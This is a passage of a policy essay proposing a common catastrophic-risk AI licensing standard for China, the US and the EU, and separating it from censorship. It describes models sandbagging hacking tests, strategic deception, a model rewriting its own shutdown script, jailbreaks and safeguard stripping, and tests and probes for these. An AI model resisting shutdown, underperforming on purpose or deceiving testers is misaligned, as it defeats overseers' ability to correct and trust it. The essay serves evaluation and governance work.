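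The standard would also have to specify who receives the reports. Chinese and American companies are unlikely to report security failures to each other's governments within three days. Each licensee could instead report to its own regulator, which would send a short summary to the others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, think that a common definition of an "AI incident" could make separate national systems compatible. They add that existing databases depend on news reports and so miss incidents that never become public.

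The grounds for suspending a licence have the least existing agreement to build on. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies including the Chinese developer Zhipu promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The promise had no legal force and did not define the thresholds (Fortune, 2024). The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* mostly wanted companies to disclose a breach of a threshold, but could not agree on what else a company should do.

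A licensing standard has to specify the grounds for suspending a licence. Reasonable grounds would be a model that crosses a red line, safeguards that fail and are not fixed, stolen weights, a concealed incident, or a refusal to let inspectors in. China can take a service offline and the European Commission can restrict or recall a model, so both already have powers that a suspension rule could build on. SB 53 provides for fines but not suspension. For an open-weight model, suspension could stop the developer from publishing the next version but could not recall copies people already have.

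### The clause on national content law

The last part would keep political content out of the common licence. No existing law contains such a clause, so a drafter would have to write something like: "Each state may regulate model output for other purposes. No state may refuse, suspend or withdraw the common licence for reasons outside the listed risks."

The first sentence lets China keep its filing test, the EU its rules on fundamental rights and the United States its order on "woke AI". The second restricts all three. A regulator could keep a model off its own market because it wrote an essay about Taiwan, but could not report the model to the other states as unsafe for that reason.

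A third sentence in the clause should exempt authorised safety tests from content law, which could otherwise obstruct them. For example, a regulator might forbid a foreign evaluator to ask a model about nerve agents on the grounds that the answer would be illegal content.

Companies have some experience of combining several governments' rules in one document. In November 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, published an example safety framework that marks which passages come from the European code and which from SB 53 (METR, 2025). Adding Chinese rules would be harder, because the two Western texts were already similar.

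### Proposals close to this design

States could enforce such a standard through the system of certifying states that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. Certified states could refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified states and restrict chip exports to them. Each state would license its own developers, so American inspectors would not have to enter Chinese laboratories, but each licence would be only as reliable as the government that issued it. A government that wanted its leading company to beat competitors could license a dangerous model, and the certifying body would have to detect this and then punish a major power.

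The 2026 proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks is closer in scope. It comes from Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by a think tank in Mumbai. The compact would not try to harmonise all AI regulation and would concentrate on the most severe risks. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) lists its five parts:

- an accord that defines unacceptable systems, namely those that enable weapons of mass destruction or could lead to irreversible loss of human control
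- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing the risks
- an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses
- an international insurance facility, whose insurers would demand safety standards before covering a risky system
- a "two-key" rule for the most dangerous scientific models, which would need approval from both the developer and an independent body before release

The two-key rule amounts to a licence, though it isn't called one. The insurance facility is an interesting addition, but insurers price risks from past losses, and they would have few or none to use for a catastrophe.

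Strategic Foresight Group also suggests that importing countries could impose safety conditions on any AI sold in their markets, which would give Brazil or South Africa some influence even though neither builds frontier models. Such conditions would help enforce a common standard, but they would be less effective against open-weight models that anyone can download or dangerous models that never leave the laboratory.

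The compact's supporters are more optimistic about agreement than the evidence supports. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) reported that countries were adopting complementary approaches to four extreme risks, which GCSP calls the risks "nobody disputes". One of the four is large-scale manipulation, which SB 53 omits and which Siddiqui and colleagues found is little recognised in China. ICT4Peace describes this danger partly as harm to "democratic processes", which Beijing and Washington would interpret differently. The compact itself is more promising because it is narrower, covering only weapons and loss of control.

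Scientists from both sides have gone further than either government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Wasil and Durgin quote the group's 2023 call for "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy. During training and again before deployment, developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators that their systems would not cross these lines. A later IDAIS statement, issued in Beijing, proposed specific lines, including autonomous replication and deception of regulators.

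This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence should, but it is very demanding. Nobody can terminate every copy of an open-weight model, and a developer can't yet prove that a model would never deceive regulators, only that it did not do so in a test. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also calls for independent audits and verification of safety claims, according to its summary. The scientists signed as individuals, so none of these statements commits a government.

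Two other proposals show how the scope could grow. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would license higher-risk AI on common safety standards, but would allow very high-risk AI only in an international laboratory and ban the most extreme kinds until adequate safety measures exist. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns of engineered pandemics in the same sentence as disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. All of this may deserve a treaty, but a licensing standard that covered it all would no longer be limited to catastrophic risk, and China and the United States would again disagree about what "disinformation" means.

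### Which tests could rivals share?

A test of an AI model's biological knowledge can itself be dangerous, because good questions and answers show a reader which steps matter in making a weapon. Bucknall and colleagues considered the broader risks of working with a rival country on AI safety: cooperation might advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give somebody a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

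They applied these questions to four areas of work. They found that shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident definitions, were relatively safe, as was research on ways to verify claims about AI systems. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations were riskier. Most of the draft standard consists of protocols, which rivals could negotiate without revealing secrets to each other. The exception is the evaluations, which the licence depends on.

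Part of the problem is elicitation, the methods that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved its results on many tasks and was later used in ordinary products. A tester who shares a new elicitation method may therefore help a rival improve its model. A precise measure of a dangerous ability could also help someone trying to build that ability by showing whether they were making progress.

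Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals concentrate on less sensitive evaluations, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. This is sensible advice for scientists looking for a first joint project, but it does little for a standard limited to catastrophic risk, which leaves those subjects to national law.

It would be better for China and the United States to share the testing method and each keep their dangerous material to themselves. They could agree on how many novices take part in a biological test, how long they get, what the comparison group may use and how large a difference counts as crossing the threshold. Each country's biologists would then write their own tasks. The two countries could also share general evaluation software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which are both public. The international network of AI safety institutes has already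 used both in a joint exercise. Tests of monitoring and control systems also seem fairly safe to share, because they measure whether people can catch a misbehaving model and don't show how to make one more capable.

If each country writes its own test tasks, a government could protect its companies by writing easy ones. As a partial remedy, both countries could run their tests on the same older open-weight model. If the model appeared harmless on the Chinese test and dangerous on the American one, the tests would not be equivalent, and the countries could discover this by exchanging only the scores. A government could still tune its test to give the right result on that model, so inspectors would need a way to examine the tasks under supervision. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private.

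A country that helps design a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. They also cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A list of test conditions is similarly simple, unlike a complete biological evaluation.

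Forums for discussing such methods already exist. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of a scientific exchange in May 2026 and lists people from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Governments would still have to decide what to do with the results. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that technical standards bodies limit themselves to ordinary product safety and that the two governments discuss dangerous capabilities directly. If that advice were followed, officials would have to negotiate the thresholds, though engineers could write the rules for test reports.

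### Two models under both sets of rules

Suppose the common standard's biological threshold is reached when novices complete twice the share of planning tasks that people with only the tools of 2021 complete. The comparison group completes 18% of the tasks, so the threshold is 36%.

Osprey, a hypothetical model, gives acceptable answers to 96% of the 1,000 sampled questions in the Chinese content test, but novices who use it complete 54% of the biological tasks. Wren, also hypothetical, gives acceptable answers to only 70% of the questions, while novices who use it complete 21% of the tasks. Wren also stays below every other threshold. In this example, both models meet all the remaining filing requirements.

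| | Osprey | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese content test (pass mark 90%) | 96%, pass | 70%, fail |
| Biological threshold (36%) | 54%, crossed | 21%, not crossed |
| Common catastrophic-only licence | Withheld until safeguards hold | Granted |
| Chinese law | Can complete filing | No public launch until the answers improve |
| EU law | Must reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Can launch after reporting to the AI Office |
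| California law | Must follow the developer's own safety framework | Must follow the developer's own safety framework |

Osprey's 96% has no bearing on whether it gets a common licence. Even though Osprey crossed the biological threshold, the regulator can grant one if the developer runs the model on its own servers, adds monitoring and blocks dangerous requests, and an independent team fails to get around these measures. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the regulator still refuses, since anyone who downloaded them could remove the protections.

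Wren's 300 unacceptable answers do not affect its common licence, whether they call for Taiwan's independence or insult an ethnic minority. But if most of them were discriminatory, a European regulator might still ask whether the model posed a systemic risk to fundamental rights, and an American agency might decline to buy it if the developer had built an ideological judgement into it.

If Osprey's safeguards hold, both developers receive the same common licence, but only Osprey's developer can offer its model to the Chinese public. Wren's developer would first have to retrain its model to answer questions about China acceptably, and it would have no grounds to object under the common standard.

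## Where is catastrophic risk hard to separate from political content?

A standard limited to catastrophic risk depends on testers being able to tell whether a model is dangerous without judging its politics. They can do this for biological weapons, because biologists can test whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen without taking a view on Taiwan. Staff who don't know biology can check the model's answers against Chinese content law, and each test can have its own pass mark. CAISI already separated the two subjects in its report on GLM-5.2.

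Catastrophic risk is harder to separate from political content when a test relies on a contested word such as "terrorism", or when it measures what a model will output instead of what it can do.

### How far does the censorship reach?

Most experiments suggest that the effects of political training on Chinese models are concentrated on certain subjects. If it changed everything a model did, no test could leave politics out. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, generally 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, so general weakness in the Chinese models can't explain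 all of it. However, seven of the nine models date from 2023, and the study can't prove that Chinese regulation caused the refusals.

Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used a much broader set of social issues and found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.9% for its GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals were mostly about topics such as the persecution of intellectuals in China. An inspector who looked only at the overall refusal rate would learn very little about censorship or safety.

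In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They asked models in English for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of requests that four Chinese and four American models refused.

| | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
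| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Chinese models in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign countries was much smaller. This was partly because the models often deflected instead of refusing, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. They sent users to official channels or hedged heavily in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English.

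Chinese models can also repeat the official line when asked about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a research institute in Bratislava, covers four Chinese models and 40 topics in 36 countries, with Taiwan treated separately. On the ten most affected topics, official Chinese positions replaced much or all of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party. But the models answered normally about food, geography and most technological subjects. CEIAS asked each question once per language and used Claude, an American model, to score the answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

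Chinese censorship may also bias Western models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of such bias in every model it evaluated, and Fortune (2026) reports that material from China's controlled media may have affected American models through their training data. There is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated those models. A rule that excluded political answers from a common licence would therefore have to apply to both American and Chinese models.

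### Manipulation

A Chinese official could apply the European code's definition of harmful manipulation to a model that helps activists spread an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, while a European official could apply it to a model that steers millions of people towards the Chinese Communist Party's account. Both would be worried about mass influence by AI, but each would want to restrict the model the other preferred.

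The problem also extends to support for governments. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise peaceful support for a government, but only 24% of requests to express such support. For opposition, the figures were 66% and 42%. If these models refused to plan a mass influence campaign in a test, evaluators might mistake a general avoidance of political organising for a safeguard against manipulation.

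A better test would focus on methods, such as fake identities, forged evidence and concealed sponsors, and set the campaign in an invented country. Liu and colleagues' results give this design some support, because the Chinese models treated fictional places much like foreign ones. But the CEIAS results suggest that a sensitive topic can trigger official language wherever the question is set.

Even a good version would miss manipulation that uses only carefully chosen true statements, published under the sponsor's real name. Governments do this routinely, and they would probably object to a licence that counted it as a catastrophic risk. This is another reason to leave manipulation out of a first common standard.

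### Terrorism and extremism

Almost every government wants to stop terrorists from getting biological weapons, but the word "terrorism" could bring political content into a treaty. The Chinese content standard that CSET translated lists "promotion of terrorism or extremism" directly after separatism and undermining national unity. Governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. The United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorist lists in 2020, while China still treats it as a terrorist threat.

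A capability test can avoid political judgments, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. California's SB 53 mostly takes this approach, defining catastrophe by deaths, damage and what the model did.

Terms like "terrorist" and "extremist" are harder to avoid in rules about users. If a licence required developers to refuse service to "terrorists and extremists" and report them to the authorities, a Chinese regulator could demand the names of Uyghur activists who had asked a chatbot for help with a leaflet, and could say that the common standard required it. The duty should depend on what the user tried to do, such as repeatedly seeking help with a listed weapon.

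### Whose control?

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists keeping AI "always under human control" among its principles but, like the American and European documents, doesn't specify which humans should have that control. Sheehan and Singer describe the party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control".

Chinese rules put the developer and the regulator above the user. TC260 lists refusing a user's instructions as a possible sign that a model is departing from expected behaviour, but the filing test requires a model to refuse at least 95% of certain requests. These are compatible only if "expected" means what the developer and the regulator expect. American companies also train models to refuse some users' requests, so in practice both sides put the developer above the user.

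The two sides are more likely to disagree about how much control the state should have over developers. TC260 also complains that the makers of closed models design the safety rules alone and with little transparency, and that outsiders can't easily audit them. Many Western safety researchers would agree. But the complaint could justify either independent audits or giving the CAC a say in how a model answers questions.

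A common standard could test only whether a model obeys the people authorised to stop or change it, whom the licence would name. An inspector would have one of them order the model to stop in the middle of a long task, then check whether it stopped, stayed stopped and left the monitoring tools alone. The same test would work in Hangzhou and San Francisco, even if the Chinese list included officials and the American one did not. It would not show whether those people *should* have that power, so a model could pass even if a government used it to persecute its critics.

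### Honesty

Whoever licenses a model needs to know whether it hides its abilities, because a low score on a hacking test means little if the model did badly on purpose. This is harder to tell with Chinese models because their developers have trained them to avoid or distort certain facts.

In Pan and Xu's study, about 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A model might give such an answer because it lacks the correct information.

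But the models often have the facts that their answers omit or misstate, as *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) showed. The researchers asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics, ten times each, and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts. The smaller model revealed 26% of the facts at first, and 73% after the researchers retrained it on examples of honesty unrelated to these topics. The retraining could not have taught it the missing facts, so it must already have had them. Both models could also identify many of their own false answers as false when the researchers presented the answers as another system's work.

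The researchers chose the questions that had produced the least accurate answers out of 960, so their results do not show how often these models mislead people in general. They took the reference facts from one American model and checked them with another. This method is practical, but a Chinese regulator would be unlikely to accept facts about Xinjiang that were supplied and checked by American models.

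Whether a censored answer counts as deception depends on what produces it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish conditioned deception from strategic deception. Conditioned deception is a learned or instinctive response to a cue, like an opossum playing dead. Strategic deception is a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve a goal. A model that recites the official account whenever someone mentions Tiananmen is probably closer to conditioned deception. A model that deliberately fails a hacking test because it expects a good score to delay its release is deceiving strategically. This deliberate failure is probably evidence of misalignment, but reciting the official account is not, because the developer wanted the model to do so.

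A tester who treated official answers as misaligned deception would fail many Chinese models for following Chinese law, which would bring content control back into the common licence. Treating every evasion as censorship would also be a mistake, because a company could then blame an overactive content filter when its model dodged questions about its own cyber skills.

Common methods of detecting deception do not reliably separate catastrophic risk from political content. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes four methods: changing the incentive to deceive, reading the model's reasoning, comparing its stated intentions with its actions, and examining its internal activity. Reading the reasoning can easily cause a false alarm. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes cases in which DeepSeek-R1 planned a detailed answer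 to a request involving Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, and then replied only that it couldn't help. An inspector would see that the model planned one thing and did another, and scheming might look the same.

Internal probes have a similar weakness. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on simple honest and dishonest statements and found that the probes could also pick out censored answers. Such probes are useful for detecting falsehoods, but they do not show whether a model was following its training or pursuing an aim of its own.

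### An honesty test without politics

Changing the incentive is more promising. The tester would choose subjects without an official line, such as chemistry, computer code or the model's own actions during a task, which the tester can check against logs. The tester would then keep the task the same and change only what the model might gain by hiding something.

Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of hacking exercises, but only 45% when it is told that developers will withhold any model scoring above 50%. The same model gives the official account of Tiananmen in nine conversations out of ten, whatever the incentive. The drop on the hacking exercises looks strategic because it follows the incentive. The political answers don't change, so they look trained in, and only the drop would count in the licensing decision. The tester should run the comparison in both Chinese and English, since language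 affects how these models avoid a subject.

This design has several blind spots:

- **Recognition.** A model may see through the invented incentive and behave well in both conditions. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who was likely to have written the prompts in a well-known honesty benchmark, and it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.
- **Trained concealment.** A developer could train its model *always* to understate its hacking skills. The score would stay low under every incentive, so the comparison would find nothing. Testers would need to retrain the model or use other methods to draw out what it can really do.
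- **Adaptable censorship.** A model might give the official answer only when it thinks an official is watching. That would look strategic even if the developer had intended it.
- **Dangerous official lies.** If officials were playing down an epidemic, a model might repeat their account to a doctor asking about unusual pneumonia cases. The answer would be political, but it could also contribute to a catastrophe.

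The last gap is the hardest to close because a test could cover it only by judging whether a government's statements were true, which a standard limited to catastrophic risks is meant to avoid.

Better tools for examining models might help testers work out why a model gave a false answer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a feature inside Qwen3-8B that responds to Chinese government narratives, and one inside Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that responds to claims of American superiority. If the Qwen feature were active during a false answer, a tester would have some reason to suspect political training. This would still be weak evidence, because the feature could also be active while the model was deceiving the tester.

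### Does political training affect unrelated work?

Even a carefully designed split between catastrophic risk and political content would be hard to maintain if political training made a model more dangerous at ordinary tasks. CrowdStrike claims to have found an example. It gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added details that should not have mattered, such as who the customer was. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

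Without the added details, 19% of the code had serious security flaws. This rose to 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code, and the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't intend this. It guesses the cause was "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow subject has bad effects elsewhere. The model may have learned to associate these groups with something negative and then behaved badly when they were mentioned.

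CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products, so it benefits from alarming findings about AI-written code. The Tibet figure appears to rest on just 250 programs. With 121 combinations and that many programs in each, a few differences of this size could arise by chance. However, the company reported significant effects for several political terms, which are harder to dismiss. It also checked its automated grader against a person's scores for 85 programs.

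*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes several attempts to replicate the result, all of which failed. The attempt closest to the original used two of CrowdStrike's political triggers and a control, with 20 tasks and five runs of each, and found no noticeable difference.

That does not refute CrowdStrike's finding, because a hundred programs per condition would often be too few to detect a rise from 19% to 27%. In one experiment, the grader also rated 85% of the ordinary code as vulnerable, which left little room for a political trigger to raise that rate. The replicators admitted that they lacked a security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details they needed. The effect is plausible but unconfirmed, and a larger replication with a published grading method would be worth funding.

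A catastrophic-risk test could check for this possibility without scoring the model's political opinions. The tester would ask the model for control software for a power station in Texas, then for the same software for one in Tibet, and compare the security flaws. If the Tibetan version were consistently less secure, the licensee would have to fix the code.

### Does content work help or hinder safety work?

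Chinese developers already put a good deal of effort into controlling what their models say. The filters, classifiers, test questions and monitoring staff that the content standard requires could also help reduce catastrophic risk. A company that has them could add pathogens to its filters more easily than a company starting from nothing, and TC260's proposal to keep weapons data out of training would need much the same filtering.

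The relevant companies also have the expertise. DeepSeek, MiniMax and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the content standard, according to CSET's translation, so some of their staff know how to turn a vague legal duty into a test with a pass mark. There is little direct evidence that companies have reused this work, and the best example may be MiniMax's blocking of viruses and phishing software.

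The opposing view is that content control takes attention away from dangerous capabilities. Sheehan and Singer call politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules and judge that Chinese evaluation of frontier risks lags behind America's. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie report, according to which the regulator's audits focused strongly on whether models gave appropriate answers to political questions. Companies naturally prepare for these audits because the results decide whether they can launch.

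The models seem to reflect these priorities. Casademunt and colleagues cite research showing that most of DeepSeek-R1's refusals were political rather than safety-related. Yet in CAISI's 2025 tests, a common jailbreak easily got past DeepSeek's safeguards. Evidently a company can build elaborate political controls and still have weak protection against misuse.

None of this proves that the content work caused the weakness. If Beijing dropped the filing test, DeepSeek might spend the savings on a more capable model and leave its safeguards as they were. China's shortage of advanced chips and lack of a binding rule on dangerous capabilities could also explain much of the gap with American companies. Better evidence would come from comparing companies' staffing and budgets before and after filing, or checking whether firms with larger content teams are better at blocking weapons requests.

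The case for reuse is strongest for misuse through a chatbot, because a filter can screen for questions about nerve agents in much the same way as it screens for separatist slogans. The case is much weaker for loss of control, which can happen without producing any forbidden text.

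## What would each side give up under such a standard?

A standard limited to catastrophic risk would not repeal any national law, but each party would give up the chance to write its broader idea of safety into a shared text. China and the United States would also take on new binding duties. These would probably be the larger concession, because they could stop developers from publishing their best models, which would be harder to accept than a lack of foreign approval for a government's content rules.

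| | Left out of the common standard | Free to keep at home | New duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Content security, complaints about export controls | The filing test and its 31 risks | Binding thresholds, limits on open-weight release |
| United States | Objections to censorship | The "woke AI" order, tests for party narratives, limits on buying Chinese models | Binding thresholds in place of voluntary promises |
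| European Union | Fundamental rights, discrimination, privacy | The AI Act and data protection law | Few, since the European code covers the main risks already |

### China

China would give up the idea that other countries should recognise content security as part of safety. Sheehan and Singer thought it unlikely that content control would lose its leading place in China's own AI rules, and a narrow standard would give China no reason to change that. But with international recognition, Chinese diplomats could have answered complaints about censorship by pointing to a treaty in which the United States and the European Union agreed that an AI system's political answers can be unsafe.

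A broad negotiation about "safety" would also let Chinese officials raise American export controls, which TC260 counts as a safety risk, at every meeting. Without one, they could still complain elsewhere. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. TC260 already names that organisation as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety. But Washington decides who gets the chips, and complaining in a forum it can ignore is much less useful than complaining directly to American negotiators.

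Finally, China would have to accept capability thresholds, which American companies wrote first. Dong's objection to the judgement on Mythos was largely about this. The concession has become smaller since 3 December, when DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy refers to red-line categories from the second version of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A Chinese negotiator could now propose a Chinese text that a leading Chinese developer already uses.

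DeepSeek's four risks would be familiar to AI developers in San Francisco. They are cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which is the European list without radiological and nuclear weapons. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that the company's definition of loss of control includes models that copy themselves, deceive people, seek power or resist changes to their goals.

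### The United States

American politicians of both parties object to Chinese censorship. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of covertly shaping its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, and said Chinese law requires this. If it does, a licence condition against the practice would exclude every developer that serves the Chinese public. Washington would therefore give up a demand that China could meet only by changing its law.

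Some Americans will still see this as a loss, because they want to use access to foreign markets to press for less censorship. That pressure would probably be weak, since a Chinese developer that abandoned the official line would lose its home market first.

American developers would lose some freedom, because a binding threshold is regulation. When the White House presented its accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

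How much freedom developers would lose depends on how much they have now. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the US administration has not published the framework behind its "de facto" licensing, so it is unclear even which models it covers. A company that already has to wait for permission might well prefer a written threshold. Officials would lose more, because published criteria would make it harder to block a model for reasons they do not want to disclose. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Washington would have to change it before joint testing could begin.

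### The European Union

The EU would have to leave out more of what it means by safety than the United States would. Protections for fundamental rights and privacy, and against discrimination, would stay in European law, but Chinese and American licensees would not have to meet them elsewhere. Some Europeans would see this as a step backwards. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and Siddiqui and colleagues note that it acknowledged risks to human rights, privacy and fairness as well as catastrophic harm.

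The declaration is not binding, however, and the EU had little prospect of turning it into licence conditions. Privacy was the one major risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap between China and the United States, and the US government has since become suspicious of efforts to correct bias in models. The commercial cost also looks limited. Any company that sells in the EU must follow EU law, so European developers would be at a disadvantage only in other markets, where a rival might need only the common licence.

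All three parties would give up coverage of risks that are easier to agree on. The two with strong overlap in the study were unreliable systems and poor information for users, and the standard would exclude both because neither is catastrophic. Governments could address them in a separate voluntary text, which would require little and would give European negotiators a result to present at home.

### Open-weight models

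Limits on open-weight release could be China's largest concession under the standard. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, found that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In late 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models there came from Chinese laboratories.

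The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China investigated three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's assistant, built on Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to the committees' figures reported in *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The three companies used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so wide use does not necessarily bring in revenue.

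Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains why developers still give their models away. Open release attracts investors and talented staff, and people who build on Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve millions of users while training the next model. Open release eases this problem because people who download a model run it on their own hardware. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* quotes the commission's similar conclusion that the open ecosystem keeps China close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints". A rule that allowed the strongest models only as hosted services would therefore hurt Chinese developers more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which already keep their best models closed.

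The safety case for such a rule is also strong. The House committees found that anybody can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights also gets the model without the provider's filters. ChinaTechNews reports that in an evaluation DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, the DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with those filters on and in 40% with them off.

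These models are also becoming more dangerous. Webster cites a joint American and British assessment from the summer that put the offensive cyber abilities of top Chinese models significantly behind. But in September, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that Zhipu's model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The developer competes with Zhipu, so its report calls for some caution, but NIST also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date. The committees add that someone breached several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, though this doesn't show whether the attacker could have done it with another model.

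DeepSeek's policy is one answer to the problem. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without the filters around its own service. It then gives the model a level for each of the four risks:

- L1 means the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the usual safety assessment.
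- L2 means it equals or beats that model but falls short of the leading closed ones. Publication requires an analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- L3 means it equals or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish it only after documenting a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that DeepSeek promises to cancel a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. The committee has at least seven members from the company's own departments and invites outside experts when it sees a need. 刘 cautions that it is unclear whether AI companies will strictly keep the safety promises they write for themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

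The levels depend on what competitors have released, a weakness that a common standard would need to avoid. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 40 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 70. A new DeepSeek model that scores 50 is at L2. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 55, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it can hack as well as before. DeepSeek could fairly argue that its model adds little danger once a better one is free to download. But if every developer reasons this way, they can all move past a dangerous level of capability together, and only a fixed threshold would stop them.

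Neither government has settled its position. In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Webster points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown on open weights, since China already monitors its internet closely, but thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might.

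Beijing also has commercial and strategic reasons to restrict its best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials discussed export limits at meetings that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026), analysts say a change in regulation might be close. If China closes its best models for its own reasons, it would give up much less under the common standard.

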